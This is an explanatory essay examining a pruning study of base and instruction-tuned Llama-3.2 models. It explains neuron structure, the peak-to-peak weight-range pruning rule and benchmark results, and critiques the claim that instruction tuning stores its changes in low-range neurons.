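# Where instruction tuning stores its changes: what pruning base and fine-tuned language models shows

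## What is instruction tuning, and how can pruning show where its effects are stored?

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a language model that only continues text into one that responds to requests. A developer first trains a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This produces a base model. If a user types "Name three rivers in France", a base model may well continue with "Name three rivers in Spain", because sentences like that often appear in lists of quiz questions. The developer then trains the same network further on requests and suitable responses, and the resulting instruction-tuned model answers the same prompt by naming three rivers.

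This further training changes only the model's weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies whatever passes through it. The tuned model keeps the base model's layers and their shapes. Any difference in their behavior must therefore come from the changed weights, so we can ask which ones are responsible. In a pruning experiment, Martra (2025), *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, removed parts of small Llama-3.2 models and proposed that tuning leaves its changes in neurons whose weights span a narrow range. Testing this claim requires knowing what a neuron consists of and what removing one takes out of the model.

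### From the base model to the tuned one

Developers usually tune in stages. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives an open recipe with a different kind of data for each stage. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example requests with good answers, still by predicting the next token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers problems that a program can mark and earns a reward only for answers that pass. *Tülu 3* used maths problems and precisely worded instructions for this stage.

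The training stages can move a model's score in different directions. The largest Tülu 3 model (405 billion parameters) scored 82.4 on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, after SFT, 85.0 after DPO and 86.0 after RLVR. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4 after SFT to 59.9 after DPO, then rose to 67.3 after RLVR.

Not every developer follows this order. The makers of Apertus 1.5 8B ran reinforcement learning before DPO and finished with a separate alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card describes several rounds of training for the Llama 3.2 models, each with SFT, rejection sampling (generating many answers and keeping the good ones) and DPO. The card also says that Meta pruned the small base models and used the outputs of larger Llama 3.1 models as training targets to recover performance, so anyone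 who prunes them now starts from models that have already been pruned once.

A base model can also have trained on instructions already. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining, which covers 100 billion tokens and comes before any tuning. Some of the apparent effects of instruction tuning may therefore already be stored in such a model's base weights.

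The object that the tuning stages produce between them is the weight difference. If θ stands for the full list of a model's weights, then

Δ = θ_tuned − θ_base

Δ, also called the delta or the task vector, has a positive, negative or zero entry for each weight. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same subtraction in *Weight Patching*, and are careful not to assume that the two models differ only in the ability under study. They are right to be careful, because Δ contains every change that tuning made. Changes that produce a politer tone or better arithmetic are mixed with those that help the model follow instructions, and Δ alone doesn't distinguish them.

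When a developer releases a checkpoint after each stage, as Ettinger and colleagues did, researchers can split Δ into the changes from base to SFT, from SFT to DPO, and from DPO to the final model. However, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct starts from a model that had already gone through SFT for long step-by-step reasoning. Subtracting the base model from Olmo 3 Instruct therefore also captures whatever changes remain from the reasoning training. For Llama 3.2, outside researchers have only the base and final models, so they can compute only the total Δ.

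### What one neuron consists of

A Llama model is a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position by itself. The neurons are in the feed-forward part. It takes in a vector x and puts out a vector h:

h = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

In Llama-3.2-1B, x has 2,048 entries. W_up and W_gate each have 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, so each expands x into 8,192 numbers, and W_down brings these back to 2,048. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU is z·σ(z), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. SiLU returns nearly z when z is large and positive, and nearly zero when z is strongly negative, which is why W_gate acts as a gate.

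One neuron is one of the 8,192 lanes through this formula. Neuron number j has a column of gate weights g_j, a column of up weights u_j and a row of down weights d_j. It computes a single number, its activation:

a_j = (x·u_j) × SiLU(x·g_j)

The neuron then adds a_j times d_j to the output, and h is the sum of these contributions over all neurons. The gate and up weights determine when the neuron is active and how strongly, while the down weights determine what it adds to the output when active. Each neuron in Llama-3.2-1B has 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 weights, and each feed-forward layer has about 50 million.

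Because the layer multiplies the gate and up values entry by entry, removing a neuron means deleting its column from both W_gate and W_up, along with its row in W_down. If only column 17 of W_up is deleted, the two lists have 8,191 and 8,192 entries and can't be multiplied. Deleting column 17 from W_up and column 42 from W_gate makes the lengths match, but at the 25 positions in between, each neuron's up value is multiplied by its neighbour's gate value, which gives wrong results. It is easier to silence a neuron without shrinking the matrices, by setting its gate column to zero. SiLU(0) is 0, so the product is also 0.

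Researchers dispute whether single neurons are meaningful units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in one open model have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. On the other side, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that the number of neurons a model needs for each token keeps rising with size, from about 14,000 to about 286,000 across the Gemma 3 family. Researchers can run pruning experiments without settling this dispute, but the results are harder to interpret if a neuron does several jobs, because pruning it removes all of them at once.

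### Removing weights and removing neurons

Pruning means permanently removing weights from a model. Engineers mostly do it to make models cheaper to run, but it can also be used to test what a part does, by removing the part and checking what the model can no longer do. Ablation is a broader term that also covers switching a part off temporarily. Removing a gated neuron has the same effect as holding its activation at zero, because in both cases the neuron outputs nothing.

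A researcher can prune single weights, which sets scattered entries of a matrix to zero without changing its shape, or whole neurons, which shrinks the matrices. For example, pruning 40% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B leaves 4,916 of the 8,192 in every layer. Removing entire layers is cruder still. Pruning either weights or neurons requires a selection rule, a score that determines which ones are removed first.

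Evidence about individual weights does not automatically apply to whole neurons. Tuning may change a few of a neuron's 6,144 weights a good deal and barely change thousands of others. Pruning individual weights can separate these two groups, whereas pruning the neuron removes them together. Tuning could also mostly change small weights that are spread evenly across all neurons, large and small. Its changes would then be concentrated in small weights but not in neurons with small weights.

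### Deleting, reverting and transplanting

Take some set S of neurons that a researcher suspects of carrying the effects of tuning. There are three things to do with it.

| Intervention | Model to start from | Weights in S afterwards | Effect on the example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting | tuned | zero | 0.51 goes |
| Reverting | tuned | base values | 0.01 goes |
| Transplanting | base | tuned values | 0.01 arrives |

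The example weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.51 after tuning. Deleting it removes all 0.51, of which 98% came from pretraining, while reverting it to 0.50 removes only the 0.01 that tuning added. These numbers are illustrative, but the point holds whenever the change is small relative to the weight. If a tuned model gets worse at following instructions after someone deletes S, the cause may be the loss of the 0.01 or the loss of the 0.50. Reverting S tests the loss of the 0.01 alone, because it leaves the pretrained part in place.

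Transplanting runs the other way. Sun and colleagues built their method on it: they copy one component at a time from the tuned model into the base model, and for a neuron they copy the gate column, the up column and the down row together. They then ask how much of the gap between the two models the copy closes:

recovered share = (score with transplant − base score) / (tuned score − base score)

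A share of 0 means the transplant had no effect, and 1 means it transferred the whole difference. With a base score of 10, a tuned score of 40 and a score of 25 after the transplant, the share is one half. Sun and colleagues mostly apply this measure to the similarity between the model's internal state and a direction associated with the instruction, but it also works for benchmark scores.

Reverting and transplanting S can give different results because the changes from tuning interact. Reverting tests S with every other change in place, while transplanting tests it with none of them. The two measurements would be equivalent if each neuron's change added its own fixed amount to the result.

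### Necessity and sufficiency

Deleting or reverting a part of a model tests whether the part is necessary for an ability, while transplanting it into another model tests whether it is sufficient. These tests can give different results. Suppose tuning changed two neurons, A and B, and the model obeys a formatting request only if both changes are present. Reverting either neuron removes the ability, but transplanting only one into the base model does not add it. Now suppose instead that either change is enough. Transplanting A alone gives the base model the ability, but reverting A alone does not remove it from the tuned model, because B's change is still present. In this second case, a researcher who reverted one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that neither neuron stored the ability.

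A component can also be necessary without storing the change made by tuning, because it may only pass along a signal that originates elsewhere. Sun and colleagues found a clear case in Llama-3.2-3B, on the instruction to answer entirely in English capital letters. When they switched off a small number of attention heads (the units that carry information between positions), performance dropped sharply, but restoring the same heads in the base model brought back little of the ability. They infer that the tuned model needs these heads to collect and route a signal from earlier neurons, and that the change that created the signal lies outside the heads. Deletion can also damage general abilities. A model that can no longer form a sentence will fail at following instructions too, and that failure is no evidence about where tuning stored its changes.

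Sufficiency tests also have limits. The transplanted neurons may only switch on an ability that the base model's pretrained weights already mostly provide. A different set of neurons might have worked just as well. A large enough transplant also always succeeds, because copying every weight produces the tuned model. A recovered share therefore means little unless it is compared with the share from a random set of the same size, as Sun and colleagues do.

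A convincing case that a particular set of parameters stores the effects of instruction tuning would need several of these results together. The set should be small. Reverting it should remove much of the instruction following and little else, and copying it into the base model should add much of that ability. Doing the same with random sets of equal size should have neither effect.

### What the benchmarks measure

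"Little else" is meaningful only if the other abilities are also measured, and the studies of Llama-3.2 and similar models mostly use four measures.

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) describes it as 541 prompts with demands such as using given keywords, formatting the response as JSON or writing in a named language. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, counts either the prompts in which the model followed every instruction or the individual instructions it followed, and marks each strictly or loosely. Martra reports strict accuracy, while the Tülu 3 scores above count whole prompts under loose marking, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable. Even a broken model passes some of the checks by accident, so its score stays above zero.

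MMLU measures knowledge, as the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.

GSM8K measures arithmetic reasoning on school-level word problems, and the final number has to match exactly.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A model that always split its probability evenly among ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10. Perplexity has no upper limit, so it keeps rising as a model deteriorates, even after accuracy on multiple-choice questions has fallen to chance.

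## What happens when a base model and its instruction-tuned version are pruned by the same rule?

Martra, an independent researcher, mainly wanted to know how narrow a base model's feed-forward layers can become, and which abilities suffer first as they shrink. The comparison with a tuned model takes up only one short appendix, but it led to the claim that instruction tuning stores its changes in low-range neurons. The meaning of that claim depends a good deal on the rule used to pick the neurons.

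### Scoring a neuron by the range of its weights

The rule is older than the study. Martra first published it in November 2024 as a few lines of code in Hugging Face's *Making LLMs Smaller Without Breaking Them* (2024), a community article, under the name Maximum Absolute Weight (MAW). A revision of the study renamed it peak-to-peak magnitude (PPM), which describes it better. For neuron j, with gate weights g_j and up weights u_j:

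PPM_j = (max g_j + |min g_j|) + (max u_j + |min u_j|)

Each bracket is the difference between the highest and lowest weights in a column, as long as the column has both positive and negative weights. That is a safe assumption for a column of 2,048 weights. The rule prunes the neurons with the lowest totals first.

Here are two invented neurons. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that each column has only four weights.

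| Neuron | Gate weights | Up weights | PPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, −0.25, 0.02, −0.01 | 0.15, −0.20, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90 |
| B | 0.20, −0.20, 0.20, −0.20 | 0.15, −0.15, 0.15, −0.15 | 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 |

B has the lower range, so PPM removes it first, even though B has more weight in total. Ignoring signs, B's eight numbers add up to 1.40, against 0.96 for A. PPM scores A higher because of a few extreme values and ignores everything in between. In Llama-3.2-1B, a neuron's score depends on only four of its 6,144 weights, none of them down weights, so a neuron with a low range isn't necessarily weak.

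The Hugging Face article explains this choice by reasoning that neurons with the most extreme weights should, in theory, alter the values passing through them the most, so removing them should harm the model the most. The rule originally used only the maximum weight. Another developer, Mariusz Kurman, added the minimum, and the results improved.

The article also shows why the gate and up columns need a joint score. Martra's first attempt ignored the pairing, and after it removed 20% of the neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, the model responded to the prompt "Paris is the capital of" with long runs of "the the the". After Martra accounted for the pairing, a model with also 20% of its neurons removed went on to describe Paris as one of the most beautiful cities in the world.

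### Rival rules that also look only at weights

PPM needs only the weights, not example text. OptiPFair's *Usage Guide* briefly describes three alternatives in Martra's pruning library that also need only the weights. Variance of weights (VOW) ranks neurons by how widely their weights spread around the mean. Product of norms (PON) uses L1 norms, which are sums of the weights with their signs ignored. The L2 rule uses the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

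All three rules would reverse the order for the invented pair and remove A first. B's weights have the higher variance in both columns (0.040 against 0.038 for the gate, 0.023 against 0.016 for the up weights). The product of B's L1 norms is 0.48, compared with 0.22 for A. B's L2 norms are also larger, though only slightly for the gate. These rules count every weight in a column, so a neuron with many middling weights can rank above one with two very large weights.

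Before the main experiments, Martra used each of three pruning rules (PPM, VOW and PON) to remove 10% of the neurons from the base Llama-3.2-1B, and measured perplexity on WikiText and Lambada. WikiText is a set of encyclopedia articles, and Lambada is a set of passages in which the model must predict the last word.

| Rule, at 10% pruning | Lambada perplexity | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
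| No pruning | 5.75 | 11.57 |
| PPM | 20.59 | 17.45 |
| VOW | 532.36 | 50.56 |
| PON | 2,032.80 | 72.52 |

Pruning by PPM more than tripled the Lambada figure, but VOW and PON did far more damage. After pruning by PON, the model predicted the last word about as badly as if it had split its probability evenly among 2,000 candidates. One possible reason is that VOW and PON remove neurons like A early, and the model may depend heavily on those neurons' few very large weights.

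Martra dropped VOW and PON after this test, which was reasonable because a study of gradual damage needs a model that still works after the first step. Martra also says that the study's later findings are specific to PPM, but the comparison only partly supports this. It measured only perplexity, so it shows that VOW and PON break the model sooner, but not how a model pruned by either rule would have scored on following instructions.

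### The set-up

Martra tested the base versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B intact and with 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% of their neurons removed. The code ranks neurons only against others in their own layer and removes the same share from every layer. At the 40% level, a layer full of high-range neurons still loses 40% of them, even if they all score higher than the neurons kept in other layers.

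Pruning left the attention layers unchanged. In the 1B model, these hold about 168 million weights. The feed-forward layers hold about 805 million, and a 40% cut removes about 322 million of them. Meta retrained after its own pruning, but Martra didn't, so the scores measure the damage from pruning without any retraining to repair it.

The study's main variable is the expansion ratio rather than the percentage of neurons removed. The ratio is the number of neurons in a layer divided by the number of entries in the vector that enters it. Both models have 8,192 neurons per layer, but the 1B model's vectors have 2,048 entries and the 3B model's have 3,072, so their ratios start at 4.0 and 2.67. Martra considers 2.4 the best compromise for both models. Reaching it means removing 40% of the 1B model's neurons but only 10% of the 3B model's, so when the study compares them at 2.4, the 1B model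 has lost four times as large a share.

Each pruned model was scored on 13 tests under the default settings of a standard evaluation program. Besides MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval and the two perplexity measures, these covered school science (ARC-Challenge), multi-step reasoning (MUSR), and everyday language and common sense (HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and BoolQ). The other two tests use TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. MC1 checks whether the model ranks the single best answer first, and MC2 measures how much of the model's probability falls on the true answers when a question has several.

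### What pruning did to the base models

Knowledge and arithmetic got worse, as one would expect. The IFEval scores went up.

| Neurons removed | 1B: IFEval | 1B: MMLU | 1B: GSM8K | 3B: IFEval | 3B: MMLU | 3B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.104 | 0.311 | 0.064 | 0.094 | 0.561 | 0.264 |
| 10% | 0.142 | 0.251 | 0.032 | 0.131 | 0.433 | 0.135 |
| 20% | 0.128 | 0.266 | 0.021 | 0.122 | 0.291 | 0.061 |
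| 30% | 0.181 | 0.261 | 0.013 | 0.153 | 0.231 | 0.027 |
| 40% | 0.152 | 0.269 | 0.009 | 0.165 | 0.259 | 0.008 |
| 50% | 0.153 | 0.261 | 0.005 | 0.163 | 0.256 | 0.007 |
| 60% | 0.137 | 0.255 | 0.007 | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.011 |

At 40% pruning, the 1B model's IFEval score rose from 0.104 to 0.152, while its MMLU score fell from 0.311 to 0.269. The 3B model's IFEval score rose from 0.094 to 0.165 at the same level, while its MMLU score fell by more than half. Martra calls this a dichotomy between "fragile" and "robust" capabilities and summarizes the IFEval gains as 46% to 75%.

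Those percentages make the gains sound larger than they are, because the starting scores were so low. All the IFEval figures match whole numbers of prompts out of the benchmark's 541. The intact 1B model got 56 prompts right, compared with 98 after losing 30% of its neurons, a gain of 75%, and 82 after losing 40%. The 3B model went from 51 to 89, also a gain of about 75%. All twelve pruned models beat the intact model they came from, so the rise is probably more than chance. Its exact size is less certain. As pruning increases, the 1B model's count goes 56, 77, 69, 98, 82, 83, 74, and the jump of 29 prompts between two neighbouring levels is larger than the gain of 26 that the study features for the 2.4 ratio.

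The loss of knowledge doesn't look like a steady trade-off either. In the 1B model, almost all of the drop in MMLU comes with the first 10% of pruning. The score then fluctuates between 0.25 and 0.27, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, although Martra describes the decline as monotonic, meaning that it never reverses. The 3B model started with a higher score and didn't fall to this range until 30% pruning.

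Most of the other results got worse too. At 40% pruning, the 1B model's HellaSwag score fell from 0.636 to 0.374 and its WikiText perplexity rose from 11.57 to 56.33. BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, barely changed in the 1B model (0.634 to 0.622) but fell from 0.729 to 0.421 in the 3B model. MUSR, which Martra counts among the robust abilities, rose from 0.340 to 0.429 in the 1B model and stayed roughly level in the 3B model. Only instruction following and truthfulness, as measured by MC2, improved in both models.

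Martra offers an explanation for the IFEval rise, though the experiments don't test it directly. Narrower feed-forward layers may act as regularisation, making the model depend less on accidental patterns memorised in pretraining and leaving it freer to follow the prompt. Neurons with a high range would then handle procedures and instructions, while those with a low range would mostly hold facts. Martra adds that papers on methods that choose neurons by their activity, such as SliceGPT, don't report this kind of split.

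### The truthfulness scores

The second finding the study highlights is what Martra calls the truthfulness paradox. As MMLU scores fell, TruthfulQA-MC2 scores rose, from 0.377 to 0.466 in the 1B model at 60% pruning and from 0.392 to 0.457 in the 3B model. Across the seven pruning levels, the two scores correlate at −0.864 in the 3B model (p = 0.012). In the 1B model the correlation is −0.676 and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.096).

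In Martra's interpretation, low-range neurons hold misconceptions as well as facts, so removing them makes the model less likely to repeat a popular falsehood. Martra cautions in the discussion, but not in the headline, that pruning only leaves the model with less memorised material, true or false, and doesn't make it more truthful "in an analytical sense".

The higher MC2 score may only mean that the pruned model is less sure of its answers. MC2 adds up the probability on the true answers, so if a model loses track of the subject and spreads its probability more evenly over the options, its score drifts towards the share of options that are true. The score rises if it was previously below that share because the model favoured misconceptions. Spreading probability earns no credit on MC1, which hardly changed in the 1B model, going from 0.234 to 0.238. Martra takes the flat MC1 score to mean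 that pruning specifically weakens the pull of plausible wrong answers when there are several to choose from, but the score would also stay flat if the model had merely become less sure of everything.

### The same rule applied to the tuned model

All of this concerns base models. In an appendix Martra repeated the pruning on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Meta's tuned version of the 1B model.

| Neurons removed | Model | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA-MC2 |
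|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Base | 0.104 | 0.311 | 0.064 | 0.377 |
| 0% | Instruct | 0.364 | 0.456 | 0.339 | 0.438 |
| 40% | Base | 0.152 | 0.269 | 0.009 | 0.430 |
| 40% | Instruct | 0.146 | 0.261 | 0.016 | 0.437 |
| 60% | Base | 0.137 | 0.255 | 0.007 | 0.466 |
| 60% | Instruct | 0.137 | 0.246 | 0.008 | 0.444 |

Before pruning, the tuned model gets 197 of the 541 IFEval prompts right and the base model gets 56. The tuned model also solves about a third of the GSM8K problems, compared with about 6% for the base model. After 40% pruning, the gap on IFEval has closed, with the tuned model getting 79 prompts right and the base model 82. At 60%, each gets 74 right, though not necessarily the same 74.

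Pruning raised the base model's IFEval score but cut the tuned model's by more than half. Martra says the dichotomy does not replicate in the tuned model, where instruction following was fragile rather than robust as in the base model. The tuned model's arithmetic score also fell, from 0.339 to 0.016, and it lost its lead on MMLU.

The TruthfulQA-MC2 scores in the table also appear to converge, although Martra treats them as an exception that stays stable in both models and shows no convergence. In this case, the base model's score rises while the tuned model's stays at about 0.44. The gap shrinks from 0.061 to 0.007 at 40% pruning, and at 60% the base model is ahead by 0.022.

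The same rule may have removed different neurons from the two models, because PPM scored each model by its own weights. The sets of removed neurons would differ only if tuning had changed the extreme weights. The comparison also includes the tuned model's scores only at 0, 40 and 60% pruning. Its gain on IFEval had disappeared by 40%, but it could have shrunk gradually or disappeared within the first 10% of pruning, as most of the 1B base model's MMLU lead over guessing did.

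### What Martra inferred

Instruction tuning raised the model's IFEval score from 10.35% to 36.41%. Pruning 40% of the neurons lowered the tuned model's score to 14.6%, close to the base model's 15.16% after the same pruning, and heavier pruning didn't push it below the base model. Martra concludes that pruning removed only what tuning had added and left the base model's own ability to follow instructions intact. Because PPM removes low-range neurons first, the interpretation Martra calls the most parsimonious is that instruction tuning "stores its modifications in neurons with low peak-to-peak ...", while the base abilities are in high-range neurons.

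The step from what the model lost to where tuning had put it is open to dispute, because deletion takes out pretrained weights too.

It is also unclear how the inference fits with the study's account of base models. Martra proposed that in those models, high-range neurons carry procedures and instruction following, and low-range neurons mostly store facts. But a base model learns facts in pretraining, so if low-range neurons store them, a large part of the base abilities sits there rather than in the high-range neurons. The two proposals are compatible if "base abilities" means only the modest instruction following that a base model already manages. A tuned model would then follow instructions using high-range neurons for the part it had before tuning and low-range neurons for the part it gained. A network could be organised this way, but the account is no longer especially simple.

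Martra hedges the inference more than the word "parsimonious" suggests. In the appendix, Martra calls the results preliminary because they come from a single tuned model, and says that generalising them would require testing more. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was not tested because it exceeded the available computing resources. In the limitations section, Martra adds that tuning substantially alters how knowledge is distributed in the weights, so patterns found in base models may not persist in tuned ones. Martra also says that the conclusions cannot be extended to larger models, and that Mistral, Qwen and Gemma might behave differently despite their similar architectures.

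### From the first version to the revision

The first version appeared on 27 December 2025. Its abstract used the rule's older name, Maximum Absolute Weight (MAW), which suggests a different calculation. The largest absolute value among neuron A's gate weights is 0.30, but the formula gives 0.55. The summary Martra posted alongside that version already described the rule as "a peak-to-peak metric" with the formula max(W) + |min(W)|, so the revision changed the rule's name but not its calculation. Much of the revision's results section still says MAW. OptiPFair treats "MAW" as PPM, so rerunning the experiments under either name gives the same ranking.

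Both abstracts report gains of 46% to 75% on IFEval and a correlation of −0.864. Both present the rising TruthfulQA score as a better ability to tell misconceptions from facts. The revised abstract claims less novelty than the original, which described "the first systematic characterization" of the effect. The revision omits the word "first" and acknowledges that earlier published results had implicitly suggested the same split.

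Neither abstract mentions instruction-tuned models, nor does the summary posted with the first version. In the revision, the proposal that tuning stores its changes in low-range neurons appears under future work, in a call for others to prune more tuned models.

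## Does that result show that the tuning was stored in low-range neurons?

To get from a drop in scores to a place in the weights, Martra's argument takes five steps:

1. Before pruning, the tuned model passed 197 of the 541 IFEval prompts and the base model passed 56.
2. After each model lost the 40% of its neurons with the lowest range, the tuned model passed 79 and the base model 82.
3. Pruning therefore removed what tuning had added and spared the base model's own ability.
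4. If deleting some neurons destroys an ability, those neurons stored it.
5. Tuning therefore stored its changes in low-range neurons.

Nothing suggests that the measured counts are wrong, but the claim that low-range neurons stored the tuning is an interpretation. Two models can score the same for reasons unrelated to tuning, and deleting neurons can break an ability that those neurons never stored.

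### The case for the hypothesis

The hypothesis is definite only if it means that low-range neurons hold more than their share of the gains. If tuning had instead spread its gains evenly over all neurons, and each deleted neuron took away only its own share, deleting 40% of them would leave 60% of the tuned model's lead, or about 85 of the original 141 prompts. The tuned model ended up three prompts behind. With 541 prompts, chance could shift that difference by roughly 23 either way, which is too little to hide a lead of 85. So a simple proportional loss doesn't fit the result, and a concentration of the gains in the deleted neurons would explain why.

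Tuning might favour these neurons because the base model seems able to do without them. Removing the lowest 10% by PPM did far less harm than removing 10% by VOW or PON. A further revision of Martra's study also tests the L2 rule, which did far more harm than PPM, with a Lambada perplexity of 551 against 18. If low-range neurons matter least to the pretrained abilities, changing them disturbs those abilities least, so a tuning run that has to preserve them might end up making its changes there.

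This is a reasonable hypothesis, and the lost lead is what it predicts. The difficulty is that other explanations predict the same loss.

### How IFEval marks a reply

IFEval's 25 types of instruction cover things like length, keywords, punctuation and layout. A program checks whether the reply follows each instruction, but not whether it makes sense. Strict marking uses only the reply as written, while loose marking also checks versions without the first line, the last line or the bold and italic markers, and accepts the reply if any version passes.

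Counting prompts instead of instructions changes the score. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Google's PaLM 2 S followed 56% of the individual instructions but passed only 43% of the prompts. But according to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), 56.4% of the prompts contain only one instruction, 33.1% contain two and 10.5% contain three, so a model can pass about 305 prompts by meeting a single condition.

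The endless "the the the" from Martra's first failed pruning attempt would pass some of IFEval's prompts. By default, according to *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), IFEval lets a model write up to 1,280 tokens and always takes the most probable next one, so a model that falls into a loop can write hundreds of words. This reply would pass a prompt that asks for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words, one that asks for a riddle without commas, and one that asks for a parody without the word "parody". It would fail any prompt that requires a title in angle brackets or a particular closing sentence, and certainly the one for a cover letter that may use the word "the" only once.

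A model that breaks down by stopping early would pass a different set of prompts, such as the request for a blog post about Japan in under 300 words. Replies with no text are easier to rule out. On IFBench, a similar benchmark, an empty response fails every constraint, according to the AI company Liquid AI. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on Arabic-centred models, describes a stricter rule in its own IFEval-style test, which gives zero to any reply that is incoherent or repeats itself excessively. The paper that introduced IFEval describes no such check.

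### How much a model can score by accident

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, measured how often models meet a formatting instruction by accident. They removed the formatting instructions from IFEval prompts and marked the replies as if the instructions were still there. Four tuned models still scored around 10%, for instance because a model happened to write a sentence without commas. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports individual scores of 6.8% to 11.9% for the same models in a similar test.

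These were fluent replies from intact models. Both tests left out the instructions about length and forbidden words, some of which are easy to meet by accident, so the floor for the whole benchmark may well be higher. They also used loose marking and averaged over instructions, whereas Martra marked whole prompts strictly, so their numbers are only a rough guide to the floor.

The intact base models scored 10.4% (1B) and 9.4% (3B) on IFEval, about what a model gets without seeing the instruction. The 3B model scored slightly lower than the 1B model, even though it was far better at MMLU. Base models may therefore get much of their IFEval score by accident.

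Broken text can also pass IFEval's checks. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned tuned Llama models and flagged replies as degenerate if they compressed to less than 30% of their size or if one three-word sequence made up more than half of the text. At 50% pruning, between half and 70% of the IFEval replies were degenerate, yet the models still scored 0.28 to 0.31. If 70% of the replies are degenerate and the other 30% succeed as often as the unpruned model's did (0.764), the sound replies contribute only about 0.23, so some degenerate replies must have passed. The scores count individual instructions, which is one reason they are higher than Martra's.

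### Why two damaged models would score alike

After 40% pruning, both of Martra's 1B models were close to guessing on MMLU and solved only about 2% of the GSM8K problems or fewer. The base model's WikiText perplexity had risen almost fivefold, and it reached 323 at 60%. Models this damaged should get similar scores wherever the tuning had put its changes. The exact tie at 60%, with 74 prompts each, is no stronger as evidence, because by then the models had hardly any ability left to compare.

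*Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) warns about the same problem in Qwen3-14B. At 90% and 99% pruning, the method with the best average accuracy on multiple-choice tests had infinite perplexity, and its score was a "lucky guess". Pruning methods whose scores differ widely at light pruning all score near chance once the damage is severe.

The 1B model still had some ability at 40%. It scored 0.61 on PIQA, where guessing gives 0.50, and 0.37 on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 0.25. Some of the 79 and 82 passes may therefore reflect real instruction following, but the scores alone don't show which passes were accidental.

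The floor also weakens the claim that pruning spared the base model's abilities. Martra points out that the pruned tuned model didn't fall below the base model on IFEval, but if most of the base model's passes were accidental, it could hardly have fallen much further. On tests where the base model had room to fall, pruning removed more than tuning had added. The pruned tuned model scored 0.261 on MMLU, against 0.311 for the intact base model, and about 2% on GSM8K, against more than 6%.

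Martra's further revision describes the base 1B model's GSM8K score as near the floor throughout and relies on the 3B model for that benchmark instead. The same caution applies to the comparison with the tuned model, but that comparison has no 3B result to use instead.

### Did pruning really improve the base model?

Accidental passes could also explain why the base 1B model's score rose from 56 prompts to 82. The number of accidental passes depends on the kind of text a model produces. If pruning makes the model write longer, more repetitive replies with fewer commas, it will pass more prompts without understanding them any better. This would also fit the uneven changes in the scores.

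In a further revision, Martra accepts a similar explanation for the other score that rose, TruthfulQA-MC2. Martra now calls that gain primarily a measurement artifact of a model that has become less sure of its answers, and no longer presents it as better judgment of what is true. Martra still counts the IFEval gain as an improvement, even though it comes from the same damaged models.

The MC2 artifact also affects the comparison with the tuned model. The two models' MC2 scores were almost equal at 40% pruning because the base model's score rose, while the tuned model's barely changed. This could happen even if pruning left everything that tuning added intact, so the near-equal scores are weak evidence that pruning removed the gains.

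Two simple tests could show whether the rise on IFEval is real. The first is to split the score by type of instruction. Accidental passes should be concentrated in the prompts about commas, forbidden words and minimum length, whereas a model that had improved should also produce more valid JSON, titles and postscripts. The second is to repeat Stolfo and colleagues' check by scoring the pruned model on prompts that leave out the instruction. If pruning raises the score on these prompts too, the model is not responding to the instructions.

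### Pruning also deletes what the model learned in pretraining

Even if IFEval had no floor, the argument would have a second problem. Pruning removes a neuron's pretrained weights along with any changes from tuning. The estimate that 85 prompts of the lead would remain if the changes were spread evenly assumed that the surviving changes would still work, which requires the pretrained network around them to work too. For example, if tuning taught the model to end its response with a phrase the user asks for, the model still can't do so when it gets stuck in a loop before reaching the end.

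The same scores could appear even if tuning had stored nothing in any neuron. If tuning had changed only the attention layers, which Martra did not prune, every change would survive the pruning. The tuned model could still lose its entire lead, because its attention layers would be working with the output of badly damaged feed-forward layers.

Instruction following may be especially easy to damage because the model has to write a long reply. *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible (N:M) Activation Sparsity* (2025) reports that setting half of the activations in every group of 16 to zero lowered IFEval performance by about 26% but did little harm on multiple-choice questions. The proposed explanation is that small errors build up over hundreds of tokens. Suppose a model has a 0.999 probability of staying on track at each token. It would get through 200 tokens 82% of the time, but only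 13% of the time if that probability dropped to 0.99. Such a model would lose most of its lead on IFEval regardless of where tuning had stored its changes.

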